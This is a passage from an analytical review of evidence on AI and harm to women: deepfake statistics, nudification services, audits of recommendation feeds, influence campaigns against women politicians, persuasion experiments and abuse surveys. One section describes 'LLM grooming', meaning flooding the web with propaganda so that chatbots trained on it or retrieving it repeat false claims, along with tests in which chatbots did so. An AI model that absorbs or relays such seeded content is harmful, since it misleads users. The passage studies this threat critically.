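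People tend to drop the details when they repeat these figures. Döll (2024), in *How sexually explicit deepfakes undermine democracy and women's role in the EU*, attributes them only to "a study in late 2023". Malta Daily's *European Parliament Tackles Online Abuse And Deepfake Threats Against Women* reports that speakers at a conference in the Parliament applied the 98% to deepfake "content", which would include still images and audio that neither survey counted. Bentzen's May 2026 slides for the European Parliament include a chart of deepfake videos that also comes from Security Hero, and its data were about three years old by then.

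Over those three years, image and video generators became ordinary consumer products, and people now use them for advertisements, jokes, fraud and political clips. MrDeepFakes closed in 2025. A count of videos on pornography sites also leaves out the abuse that most concerns ordinary women, because a classmate who makes a fake nude usually makes a still picture and sends it to a group chat.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found a shift in targets from celebrities towards private individuals on a 4chan board where users ask each other for sexual images of particular people. The researchers used three programs to pick out sexual images from the board, then fully AI-generated ones, then photographs in which AI had altered only parts of the body. They argue that earlier research overlooked the shift because private targets are spread among many requests, their images don't circulate as widely,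 and they get less public attention. The study covers one anonymous forum, so it can't show how common such requests are elsewhere.

The claim that sexual deepfakes mainly show women has held up better than the claim that nearly all deepfakes are sexual. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable AI models, each made to produce images of a particular person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models targeted women. Many were for sexual images, though a model made to depict an actress can also produce a harmless portrait. The Grok figure is lower, at 81%, perhaps because the craze included joke pictures of men in bikinis.

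The statistic is defensible if it is limited to the deepfake videos found in two surveys, in 2019 and 2023. Nearly all of those videos were pornographic, and nearly all the people identified in the pornographic ones were women. Nobody has a reliable figure for all deepfakes in 2026, and it is hard to see how anyone could get one when so many are private.

### The nudification business

DeepNude, a computer program released in June 2019, was one of the first widely used nudification tools. Ajder and colleagues report that its developers had trained it only on pictures of women, so it didn't work on men. Its website had 545,162 visits that month, mostly within about a day of a critical news article. The developers withdrew the program, saying that the world was "not ready". Other people were soon distributing copies, and two new websites advertised an improved version. The developers then sold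 the business for $30,000.

Later surveys found many more services:

| Source | Period | Services | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, a company that analyses social networks | September 2023 | 34 | 24 million unique visitors in the month |
| San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit | First half of 2024 | 16 | 200 million visits in six months |
| Analysis reported by Wired | First half of 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million visitors a month on average |

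The figures in the table aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that traffic rose and then fell. The investigators chose different websites and measured different things. Someone who returns ten times in a month, for example, counts as one unique visitor but ten visits. Sites also close and reopen under new names, and none of the figures includes bots on the messaging service Telegram or general-purpose chatbots like Grok. The safest conclusion is that these websites have attracted tens of millions of visits a month for several years.

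Traffic is also a poor measure of abuse. Some visitors are journalists, police officers or curious people who leave without making anything, while others make hundreds of images. Some upload pictures of themselves. Researchers would need the companies' records to learn how many fake nudes these services produce.

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 popular nudification websites and found that most explicitly advertised undressing women rather than people in general. This matches EDMO's report of apps that fail on pictures of men. The bias is partly a business decision, because the owners build for the customers they expect. The resulting tools make it easier to abuse a woman than a man.

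Mainstream companies supply much of what the business needs. The analysis that Wired reported in July 2025 found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of the 85 websites, and 54 let users sign in with a Google account. It estimated that the sites could be earning up to $36 million a year. The services also find customers on social media. *Sexualized images on X*, an article by Marsh for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes a post inviting users to see a neighbour or a girl they know without clothes. Marsh argues that the problem on X goes far beyond Grok, and reports that X blocked the group's research into it.

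This dependence gives companies and governments some influence. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai banned content depicting real people. A 404 Media article cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* called the ban a major blow to the makers of such images. But a ban on one service can push users to another, as happened with DeepNude. The EU's ban on nudification tools took effect in December 2026, so there are no data yet on whether it has reduced their use.

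### How researchers test a feed

Recommendation systems, which rank the posts in a feed, may also expose people to hostility towards women. They count as AI under most definitions. Outsiders can't inspect the software, so researchers often create a new account and record what the platform shows it.

The researcher starts with an unused phone so the platform can't draw on anyone's history. They give the account an age and a sex and decide in advance how it will behave, for example, that it will watch football videos to the end and skip the rest. They then record each recommended video and label its content. As in the résumé audits, two accounts can differ in a single respect, such as their stated sex, though even identical accounts receive somewhat different videos.

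The best-known study of this kind on misogyny is *Recommending Toxicity*, from Dublin City University. Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024) set up ten accounts on ten blank phones, five on TikTok and five on YouTube Shorts. They used some of the accounts for boys and young men to look for ordinary subjects such as sport and video games, and others to look for material associated with the "manosphere", a loose network of websites and influencers hostile to feminism. Every account presented as male received anti-feminist or other extreme content within 23 minutes, including those used to look for ordinary subjects.

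The amount of toxic content then increased as the accounts watched more of it. By the final round, after about 400 videos or two to three hours of viewing, the researchers classed 76% of the recommended videos on TikTok and 78% on YouTube Shorts as toxic. Most of these were manosphere videos, but the category also included other kinds of extreme content.

The first result is more troubling because a boy who watches gym videos hasn't asked for videos about why women should obey men. But one such video in 23 minutes may be one among dozens. The second result shows that a feed recommends more of this material to an account that keeps watching it. That is roughly what a system designed to predict viewing should do, and it would presumably do the same with cooking videos.

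In *Safer Scrolling* (2024), Regehr, Shaughnessy and colleagues tried to make their TikTok accounts more realistic by basing them on the kinds of users they had identified through interviews with young people who had engaged with extreme content. Over five days, the share of recommended videos with misogynistic content rose from 13% to 56%. TikTok objected that the method did not reflect how real people use the app. The objection has some force, but TikTok holds the data that would settle it.

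Both studies are dated, because they tested software from 2023 or early 2024 and platforms adjust their recommendations constantly. Later tests have been smaller or have looked at something slightly different. In July 2024, Guardian Australia reported on Facebook and Instagram accounts for an invented young man, set up on a blank phone. The journalists didn't like or comment on anything, but after three months the feeds contained a lot of sexist and misogynistic material. This suggests that users can receive such content without showing an obvious interest in it. However, the test covered only one invented person, and the newspaper did not calculate a percentage that could be compared with other results.

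In October 2025, the campaign group Global Witness published a test of TikTok's search suggestions using seven new accounts registered to 13-year-olds in Britain. For three of them, TikTok suggested sexual searches the first time the researchers clicked on the search bar. The suggestions led to pornographic material within a few clicks. This is evidence about child safety and only indirectly about misogyny, since pornography and hostility to women are distinct, though they sometimes overlap.

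Before the 2024 US election, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a much larger test on TikTok, with 323 experiments and about 394,000 recorded recommendations. They trained some accounts on Republican videos and others on Democratic ones. The Republican accounts received about 12% more content matching their own side than the Democratic accounts did. A similar study could give hundreds of paired accounts the same viewing habits and vary only the user's gender. It would show whether a platform steers boys towards misogyny because they are boys, which a test of ten accounts can't establish.

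### What an invented user leaves out

If a test account watches every anti-feminist video to the end and skips everything else, it gives the platform a more consistent signal than a real boy is likely to give. A teenager gets bored, argues with the video, searches for something else or puts the phone down. The final share of anti-feminist videos in the test account's feed is then closer to a worst case than an average.

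Invented users also have no friends, whereas much of what young people see comes from accounts they follow and links that classmates send them. These could make exposure higher or lower than in a test. The researchers also decide which accounts to create, so the results don't measure how many real users resemble them. A feed that is 76% toxic would affect few people if 1% of boys watched the way the most interested accounts did, but millions if 20% did.

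Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of 1,181 American volunteers in 2020 for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. Exposure to alternative and extremist channels was heavily concentrated among a small group who already strongly resented women or racial minorities. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other websites. YouTube rarely recommended the channels' videos to non-subscribers.

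This is evidence against the idea that recommendations commonly turn uninterested people into misogynists. But the volunteers were adults watching the older, longer kind of YouTube video, which people usually choose from a list. TikTok and YouTube Shorts start the next video automatically. A 15-year-old whose opinions are unsettled may also react differently from an adult who has held the same opinions for decades.

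The tests of misogynistic content don't establish that feeds amplify it in Bentzen's sense, because they lack a baseline. If 13% of TikTok videos popular with young men are misogynistic, a new account whose feed is 13% misogynistic is getting a representative sample. Researchers would need to know what the same user would see in a feed sorted by date, or how common such videos are across the platform. The rise from 13% to 56% does show that the system supplies more of this content to an account that shows interest in it, which is amplification over time for that account. It may not be amplification across the platform, since other users could be seeing less.

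### Harm to a woman and exposure of a viewer

In the Grok case, people used real women's photographs to make sexual pictures of them that others could see. The picture itself harms the woman, who may lose sleep, close her account or have to explain it at work. Researchers can count this as harm without showing that the picture changed any viewer's opinion of women. The main uncertainty is how many of the images showed a real person who had not agreed, how many different women they showed, and how many people saw them.

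Like a skewed picture, a recommended video that describes women as stupid harms women as a group, mainly by changing what viewers believe or do. The tests of feeds record only that the video appeared. A boy who sees it may laugh or find it repulsive. To learn what he does next, researchers would have to follow real viewers for months, ideally with some of them randomly assigned to a different feed, and platforms rarely allow such studies.

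AI's contribution also differs. Most of Grok's users could not have made these pictures in seconds without an image tool, and many would probably not have made them at all. The misogynistic videos would still exist without a recommendation system, and some viewers would still find them, so those viewers should be excluded from any estimate of what the system adds.

Bentzen's claim that AI facilitates the abuse of women is well supported for image tools, even without the extrapolated totals. Bouchaud's collection alone contained roughly 8,600 images of women in minimal clothing. Her claim about amplified bias in the information space has weaker support from tests of feeds, which suggest that some platforms have readily shown misogynistic content to young men who watched it, and occasionally to those who had not looked for it.

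The two problems can also occur together on one platform. Grok posted its pictures publicly, so X's ranking software could have shown them to people who followed neither the woman pictured nor the man who asked for the picture, especially if the posts drew many replies. X's head of product said the platform recorded its highest engagement ever during four days of the surge, but did not mention the images. The counts cover how many images Grok posted, not how often X recommended them or to whom.

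## Investigations of influence campaigns against women

Most of the people who asked Grok for bikini pictures seem to have acted on their own, and in public. Organisers of influence campaigns usually hide, so investigators have to work out who they are as well as what they did. Bentzen's earlier work helps explain why she includes such campaigns in an EPRS briefing about women. In her slides for the European Parliament, she describes gender roles and family norms as weapons that hostile actors use to demean independent women, help governments repress them and erode trust in democracy. In her March briefing for the Parliament, she adds that authoritarian regimes have strategic reasons for suppressing women.

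### How investigators identify a campaign

The slides cite the fourth threat report of the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), which covers foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) in 2025. EEAS analysts start with behaviour, such as the way some fake accounts in a campaign known as Operation Overload publish a video and others reshare it. They record the posts, accounts, websites and methods used in each incident, then group incidents that share them. Such a group, which they call an "information manipulation set", can link several incidents to one actor before anyone knows who the actor is.

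Linking the group to a state takes other evidence, such as ownership records. The EEAS describes about a dozen news websites that looked independent but all connected to one domain. A Chinese state-owned company, set up by two state broadcasters, had registered that domain. Messages that matched the government's views would have been much weaker evidence, because people can repeat those views without working for the government.

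Shared accounts can also wrongly suggest that two campaigns are under common control. The EEAS found one network of fake accounts on X that promoted both Operation Overload, which is aligned with Russia, and Spamouflage, which is aligned with China. The EEAS thinks it more likely that both had hired the same network than that Moscow and Beijing were running a joint campaign.

Governments can add intelligence that outside researchers lack. Storm-1516 is a campaign that uses fake news websites and paid influencers. The EEAS classes it as aligned with Russia but not formally attributed to it. Germany's government publicly blamed Russia for the campaign in December 2025.

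The best evidence that a campaign used AI is often a mistake by its operators. On the Chinese-linked websites, investigators found AI error messages and prompts that operators had forgotten to delete. The file names of some website icons contained the instructions given to DALL-E, an OpenAI image generator. The evidence is weaker for Paperwall, another Chinese-aligned network. It republishes translated articles within hours, which suggests automation, but the EEAS found no clear evidence that it uses a language model. Operators who edit their AI text carefully may leave no evidence, so counts of AI use probably miss some of the most competent campaigns.

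### The EU's count for 2025

The EEAS found signs of AI use in 147 of the 540 incidents it detected in 2025 (27%), up from 41 of 505 (about 8%) in 2024. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes in the foreword that the use of AI has "increased exponentially". Two years of data aren't enough to establish an exponential trend. Analysts may also have become better at spotting AI, but the rise is probably too large for that to be the only cause.

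The EEAS cautions that its findings from these incidents aren't representative of influence activity as a whole. It doesn't monitor every region or language. X accounted for 88% of the content it recorded, partly because most other large platforms give researchers less access to their data. The EEAS attributed 29% of incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and the other 65% showed signs of coordination with networks already linked to one of the two. Analysts therefore mostly find campaigns connected to those they already know about.

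These gaps matter for any claim about women. If someone sends fake nudes of a councillor around local WhatsApp groups, EEAS analysts can't see the messages. Even if they could, the attack wouldn't count as foreign interference if the sender was a rival in her own town. Tools for detecting attacks on women are at an early stage. *Gendered disinformation and the path from online narratives to offline harm* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes two hackathon prototypes for exploring how monitoring could give early warning when online abuse might lead to violence.

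AI has helped these campaigns produce more content but has not made most of them persuasive. According to the EEAS, much of the AI material in 2025 was of low quality, and most operations attracted little attention from real people. The exception was Storm-1516, whose content typically received between 5,000 and 4 million views, although viewers did not necessarily believe it.

The EEAS counted nearly 140 individual targets but doesn't report how many were women. Three of the six politicians it names as examples are women: Kallas, Moldova's president Maia Sandu and the European Commission's president Ursula von der Leyen. These examples are too few and too prominent to indicate the share of women among all the targets.

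The report discusses gender mainly when comparing campaigns in Moldova and Armenia. Russian-aligned networks used stories about LGBTQ+ people to present Sandu as a threat to traditional values. But the main accusations against her closely resembled those against Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, who is a man. The networks portrayed both leaders as corrupt, morally depraved and subservient to the West, and falsely linked both to the exploitation of minors. This is good evidence that Russian-aligned campaigns attack Sandu, but not that they do so because she is a woman.

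### Targets in company reports

Unlike outside investigators, AI companies can see what the operators asked their AI models for. Since 2024, OpenAI has regularly reported on accounts it banned for running covert influence operations, and several of the targets were women.

In February 2025, OpenAI described a probably Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write English comments attacking Cai Xia, a former professor at the Communist Party's training school who now criticises the party from abroad. In June 2025, it described another operation that generated comments about Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in her region. The operators of the second campaign also used ChatGPT to write a performance review of their own work, a kind of evidence rarely found on social networks.

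A February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, Japan's first woman prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. One company's refusal may therefore do little to stop a well-resourced operator.

These cases show that state-linked operators use AI against women. But all three women had taken political positions that Beijing opposed, and China also targets male dissidents and foreign leaders. To show that women fare worse, OpenAI would need to publish the number of women and men among the targets and compare the attacks on them. The reports are also selective, because a company chooses which cases to publish and cannot monitor models that operators have downloaded and run themselves.

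### The NATO discussion

Military interest in the subject has grown faster than the published evidence. On 15 October 2026, the gender adviser's office of NATO's International Military Staff held a discussion on gender narratives in information campaigns. The Brussels Times' *NATO warned that gender-blind tactics may bolster adversaries’ hybrid campaigns* (2026) reports that Owen Wong, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, told the session that adversaries such as Russia increasingly use gendered disinformation to weaken public support for NATO.

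Breda Bunič, of the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, called for early warning systems to anticipate such narratives. Giovanni Galoforo, a NATO communications adviser, argued that ignoring gender "is not neutral", because it leaves weaknesses an adversary can exploit. La Tosha Walker, a behavioural scientist at NATO, said expectations about women and men can affect how people judge evidence.

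The argument is plausible, since a false story that a military alliance wants to force women into combat, for example, could appeal to people with no interest in defence spending. But The Brussels Times reports no count of incidents, no measured effect on public opinion and no discussion of AI. NATO had already adopted this position in its 2024 policy on women, peace and security. The policy warns that state and non-state actors promote gendered disinformation "to sow division", according to a passage quoted by Queen's University in Canada. The October session shows how NATO staff see the threat but adds little evidence about its size.

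### Five women and who attacked them

The table sorts five cases by what is publicly known about who was responsible.

| Target | Attack | Who was behind it | Political outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia Sandu, president of Moldova | False stories and fake videos, 2025 | Russian-aligned networks | Her party kept its majority |
| Monika Tódová, Slovak journalist | Fake audio, 2023 | Unknown | The party of the man in the audio came second |
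| Gráinne Seoige, Irish candidate | Fake sexual images, 2024 | Unknown | She did not win a seat |
| Lena Schilling, Austrian Member of the European Parliament (MEP) | Fake nudes, reported in 2026 | Apparently unknown | No known effect |
| Giorgia Meloni, Italian politician | Fake sexual videos, 2020 | Two private individuals, according to prosecutors | She became prime minister in 2022 |

Sandu's case has the clearest link to a foreign state. The EEAS found that Operation Overload targeted Moldova from April 2025. Storm-1516 focused on Armenia at first, then increasingly on Moldova as the parliamentary election approached. Its activity there peaked in September, the month of the vote. Some of the false stories about Sandu that year were openly gendered. For example, a website imitating the celebrity magazine *OK!* claimed that Sandu, who is unmarried and has no children, had sought sperm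 from gay celebrities.

Her party won about 50% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats. It might have won more without the campaign, so the result doesn't prove that the campaign failed. The networks published much of their material in Western European languages, not in Romanian or Russian, so Moldovan voters may not have been the main audience. The EEAS thinks the aim was partly to turn other Europeans against the country's leaders.

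Tódová's case is the best known and the hardest to classify. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a recording spread online in which she and Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The recording appeared during a legal ban on campaigning, which made it harder to rebut. Slovak politicians hostile to Šimečka's party helped spread it, but nobody has publicly established who made it.

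Progressive Slovakia won 18% of the vote, against 23% for Smer, whose leader, Robert Fico, became prime minister. Some journalists suggested that the recording had decided the election. To have changed which party came first, it must have moved about 2.5% of all voters directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or kept an even larger number of Progressive Slovakia's supporters at home. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, argue that there is no good evidence for such an effect. They point to low trust in institutions and to pro-Russian politicians who had spent years preparing voters to believe such stories.

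The attack also doesn't fit the usual definition of gendered disinformation. The recording portrayed Tódová as corrupt and contained nothing sexual. It probably included her because she was a well-known investigative journalist, and a male colleague could have served the same purpose. She kept working as a journalist afterwards.

Seoige, a former television presenter, stood for the Irish parliament in Galway West in November 2024. Fake sexual images of her circulated on WhatsApp during the campaign. She reported them to the police and spoke about them publicly in the days before the vote. She lost, but another candidate from her party won a seat in the same constituency. There was no poll of voters who had seen the images, so nobody can separate their effect from the effects of her inexperience as a candidate or ordinary competition within the party.

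Skai.gr's *Σεξουαλικά deepfakes* (2026) reports that someone made fake nudes of Schilling from photographs of her first public appearances. A woman who enters politics can hardly avoid publishing photographs of her public appearances. Unlike a false story about corruption, the fake images contain no claim that she can answer with documents.

Chmura (2026), in *Gender Inequality In Digital Technologies And Online Violence*, names Meloni and Cara Hunter, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, as targets of pornographic deepfakes. Police traced the phone used to upload the videos of Meloni, and prosecutors accused a man and his father. Researchers who rely on public posts usually can't trace uploads this way, which is one reason so many sexual deepfakes have no known author. The video of Hunter spread on WhatsApp shortly before the 2022 election. She won her seat by 14 votes, so even a tiny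 effect on voters could have made her lose.

No domestic political opponent is known to be behind any of these attacks, but politicians do use such methods. In October 2025, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* revealed that two members of the Dutch parliament from Geert Wilders's party ran a Facebook page that posted AI-generated images of a male rival, Frans Timmermans.

An audit of the whole European Parliament suggests that sexual attacks by unidentified people are common, something five well-known cases can't show. Shultz and colleagues searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and found 50 who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six female MEPs. The definition is broad and includes pages that mention an MEP but may never have contained an image, perhaps because the site used her name to attract visitors. The researchers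 found manipulated sexual images still online for eight MEPs, all of them women.

On these figures, women MEPs were about 18 times as likely as men to be among those affected. *La pornografía 'deepfake' contra las mujeres políticas se extiende por Europa* (Martínez Collado, 2026) gives a ratio of 33 from research by the same organisation, probably its earlier audit of national parliaments. Both ratios are too large for the limits of the method to explain.

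The headline of her article quotes a woman who calls such images a way of disciplining all women. The images may well have that effect, but it is harder to show that their makers intend it. A man who makes a fake nude of an MEP may want to drive her out of politics, sell subscriptions to a website or just look at the picture. Without knowing who he is, investigators can't tell whether the image is part of a campaign.

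### Seeding the web for chatbots

Bentzen's slides also mention "grooming" of language models. The American Sunlight Project, a campaign group led by Nina Jankowicz, popularised the term "LLM grooming" in early 2025 for flooding the web with propaganda so that chatbots repeat it. The main suspect is a Russian-aligned group of websites known as the Pravda network or Portal Kombat. According to the EEAS, the network published around 10,000 articles a day in 2025. Few people read them, so researchers suspect that they are meant for language models.

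The articles could affect a chatbot's answers if a developer includes them in a new model's training data, or if the chatbot finds one when it searches the web to answer a question. Outsiders can observe the use of web articles because chatbots often show their sources, but they can rarely check the training data because most developers keep it secret.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33% of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles. But NewsGuard asked about each story with a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and a request for help spreading it. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary user asking an open question would see.

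In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They examined 416 answers from four chatbots to questions about Russian disinformation. Only 5% of the answers repeated a false claim, and 8% referred to the network's websites. In most of the answers that referred to these sites, the chatbot warned that the source was unreliable or disputed. The references appeared mainly in answers to questions on obscure subjects that reliable sources had barely covered.

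Researchers call such a gap a data void. If the only page about an invented scandal is the original fabrication, a chatbot that searches the web will find it, whether or not anyone meant to influence chatbots. Grooming should also produce false answers on well-covered subjects, but Alyukov and colleagues found little sign of that. Both explanations can be true, since a propagandist can deliberately invent a story that no reliable source has yet addressed. Besides action against the network, data voids call for more coverage from reliable sources and better choice of sources by chatbots.

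Both studies used 2025 chatbots, which developers have since replaced. Neither set out to test stories about women, and most of their questions were about the war in Ukraine. Data voids could be a particular problem for local politicians, because a chatbot has thousands of articles with which to check a rumour about von der Leyen but perhaps none for a rumour about a town councillor. Women would be affected more than men only if people invented more rumours about them. Researchers could test this by asking chatbots about matched rumours about women and men at different levels of politics.

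### Behavioural manipulation

Bentzen's summary lists "behavioural manipulation" before influence campaigns but doesn't define it. She could mean AI that persuades people to act against their interests, feeds that keep them scrolling, or chatbots that make them dependent. The slide that links generative AI to "dopamine addiction" suggests she means feeds or chatbots. Most of the good experiments are about persuasion.

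*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these studies. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. The most persuasive models gave people a great deal of information, and more of it was false than with less persuasive models.

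AI can also affect views of candidates. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues report an experiment before the 2024 US election in which people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. The US result shows that AI can help a woman candidate as well as harm one, though one pair of candidates can't show whether gender made any difference.

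An operator might harm women by using personal information to tailor arguments to them, and one experiment gives some reason for concern. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a human or an AI. When GPT-4 knew facts such as its opponent's age, gender and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than in debates between people. Without those facts, its advantage was not statistically significant. But the experiment didn't separate gender from the other facts, and the much larger British study found that tailoring made little difference.

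Manipulation differs from persuasion in that it involves deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The false information in the British study comes close to manipulation, but the participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers measured opinions, not behaviour. None of these experiments established that AI persuades women more than men or leaves them worse off. The models tested are also old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

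There is slightly more evidence of a gender difference in dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, women reported socialising with other people slightly less than men who had used the chatbot for the same amount of time. Because everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT, the researchers had no comparison group and couldn't tell whether it had caused the difference.

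## Are women withdrawing, and are earlier gains being reversed?

In her summary for EPRS, Bentzen writes that attacks on women are meant to deter them from taking part in public life, and that negative effects on gender equality often accelerate reversals of earlier progress. If women are withdrawing, they should report in surveys that they are saying less or leaving their jobs. A reversal of progress should appear as a fall in women's share of seats in parliament and of people in the news. That share may not fall even if some women withdraw, because other women may replace them.

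### Who answered the surveys

UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned a survey of people who work in journalism, activism and human rights. It ran from August to November 2025. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) presented the first results, and a sequel with the same main title (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presented more. UN Women, UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists sent the questionnaire to partner organisations and professional groups, relying partly on recipients to pass it on, and also invited people who had taken part in a similar survey in 2020. In total, 1,588 people gave valid responses, and 874 of them answered all the key questions, although Newsday put the number of participants at more than 6,900. The two reports analyse answers from 641 women in 119 countries.

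The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, surveys members of parliament (MPs). For its report *When the public turns hostile*, Bergia and Weinberg (2026) emailed a questionnaire to every MP in Argentina, Benin, Italy, Malaysia and the Netherlands. They also sent a shorter one to 3,390 current and former MPs, chosen at random from a worldwide database. Both questionnaires went to men and women.

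The *Comparative report* of Recognize, Resist, Rise Up, a project co-funded by the EU, covers women MPs in Czechia, Germany, Hungary, Ireland and Slovakia. Between November 2025 and March 2026, researchers invited all the women in each parliament to give an interview or fill in a questionnaire.

| Participants | Number | Online abuse | AI-assisted abuse | Self-censorship or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
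| Women journalists, activists and writers in 119 countries | 641 | 70% | 24% | 41% censored themselves on social media |
| Current and former MPs worldwide, women and men | 115 | 58% | No separate figure | 17% had considered not standing for office |
| MPs in five parliaments, women and men | 404 | 65% to 77%, depending on the country | No separate figure | In Italy, 13% had considered not standing for office |
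| Women MPs in five EU countries, including a few former ones | 126 | 97% in four of the countries | No separate figure | 41% avoided some topics or restricted their activity |

### Abuse that women attribute to AI

*Tipping point* asked women whether, to the best of their knowledge, any of the online violence they had experienced involved AI. Of the 558 women who answered, 24% said yes. The share was 30% among writers and other public communicators, 28% among human rights defenders and activists, and 19% among journalists.

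Posetti and colleagues call this "strong evidence" that AI already plays a significant role in online violence against these groups. It is good evidence that some of these women have faced AI-assisted abuse, but the women had to judge for themselves how AI was used. A woman usually knows that a nude picture of her is fake, but she can rarely tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote an insult, or whether a hundred hostile accounts belong to a hundred different people.

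According to the sequel, only 6% of the women had been targets of deepfakes or other manipulated images, so most of those who mentioned AI must have meant something else. Some may have blamed AI for abuse that people wrote themselves, while others may have received AI-written abuse without realising it. Although the sequel came out in April 2026, the survey closed about six weeks before the surge of sexualised Grok images.

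The surveys of MPs provide even less evidence about AI. Bergia and Weinberg asked about insults, fake news, threats and sexual images, among other things, but didn't separate AI-generated material from the rest. The *Comparative report* combines real and altered pictures. The share of women who said someone had published humiliating or sexualised pictures of them on social media ranged from 34% in Czechia to 64% in Hungary. One Hungarian MP said someone had made fake pornographic content in her name, but the report doesn't give a total for such cases.

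### Why volunteers can't give a rate

People who have suffered abuse may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Suppose 2,000 of a country's 10,000 women journalists have faced online abuse, a true rate of 20%. If 10% of those 2,000 answer a survey but only 2% of the other 8,000 do, there will be 200 answers from women who have faced abuse and 160 from women who have not, giving a rate of 56%. Surveying ten times as many women would not correct the error if they responded at the same rates.

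The survey could also underestimate how common the abuse is, because some women may avoid a survey that reminds them of it. Posetti and colleagues say their results can't be generalised to all women in these professions, but people omit this caution when they write that 70% of women journalists and activists face online violence.

The IPU drew a random sample of 3,390 current and former MPs, but only 115 (3.4%) replied. With so few replies, random selection does not ensure that the results are representative, because those who replied may differ from the rest as much as volunteers would. Bergia and Weinberg therefore describe the results as exploratory.

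A high response rate makes a survey of a small group more informative, because it limits how wrong the result can be. In Slovakia, 27 of the 33 women MPs took part in the research for the *Comparative report*, and all 27 reported online violence. Even if the other six had never experienced any, the rate among all 33 would be 82%. In Czechia, the published percentages imply that 40 of 41 participants reported it, which is at least 60% of all 67 women MPs. In Ireland, the percentages fit 15 of 16 women reporting it, so a third of the 24 participants apparently didn't answer the question. Another 46 Irish women MPs didn't take part, so the minimum there is only about 21%. In Germany, only about 4% of current women MPs replied, and the researchers left the country out of the averages.

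The 97% figure also depends on how online violence is defined. The same report's definition includes hateful comments under a politician's posts, so a woman is counted if she received one such comment during her time in office. Few MPs have probably avoided that. The figure therefore shows that online hostility is a normal part of the job in these parliaments, but not how severe it is for a typical woman.

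Surveys of the general population can avoid some of these problems. The *EU gender-based violence survey* (FRA, 2026), which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights ran with the EU's statistical office and its gender equality institute, draws on more than 100,000 interviews in all 27 member states and tracks changes since a similar survey published in 2014. Dell'Omodarme (2026), of the news site Eunews, reports that online abuse is rising. But the survey's interviews took place between 2020 and 2024, so many came before generative AI was in common use. A sample of all women also contains very few politicians or journalists.

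Surveys of national MPs also leave out local politicians. According to an earlier EPRS briefing (2024), local politicians are especially exposed to physical violence, most of which targets property. Town councillors have no press office to read their messages, and many women start their political careers in local government. If abuse drives women out at that stage, a survey of MPs will not include them.

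### Women compared with men

A rate of abuse for women alone can't show whether they face more abuse than men. The comparison matters for representation as well as fairness. If a parliament has 30 women and 70 men and abuse drives out a tenth of each, 27 women and 63 men remain, and women's share is still 30%. Their share falls only if women leave at a higher rate than men, or if fewer women than before replace those who leave.

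The *Tipping point* survey could have provided a comparison, because 210 men answered all the key questions, but neither report gives their results. The comparison would be imperfect because the men were also volunteers, but it would be more useful than none.

The IPU's figures are mixed. In the five parliaments, 76% of women and 68% of men reported violence from the public, online or offline. In the global survey, 32 of the 50 women (64%) and about 69% of the men reported it. With so few replies, either group could easily have come out ahead by chance. Bergia and Weinberg nevertheless conclude from the global survey that women report "much greater rates of violence", contrary to their own numbers.

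They also write that 94% of women and 89% of men in the global survey had received online insults. These figures can't refer to everyone who replied, because only 55 of the 115 participants (48%) reported insults. The percentages may refer only to those who had experienced online abuse.

Men and women differ more clearly in the type of abuse they report than in the total amount. In the global survey, men reported more fake news, hacking and online threats. Women were more likely to report sexual harassment and the circulation of sexual pictures, which hardly any men mentioned. In the Netherlands, 76% of 25 women and 52% of 21 men reported online violence, and only women reported online sexual harassment. Bergia and Weinberg also cite a 2018 study of British MPs in which women reported less abuse overall on social media than men, but significantly more sexual and racial abuse.

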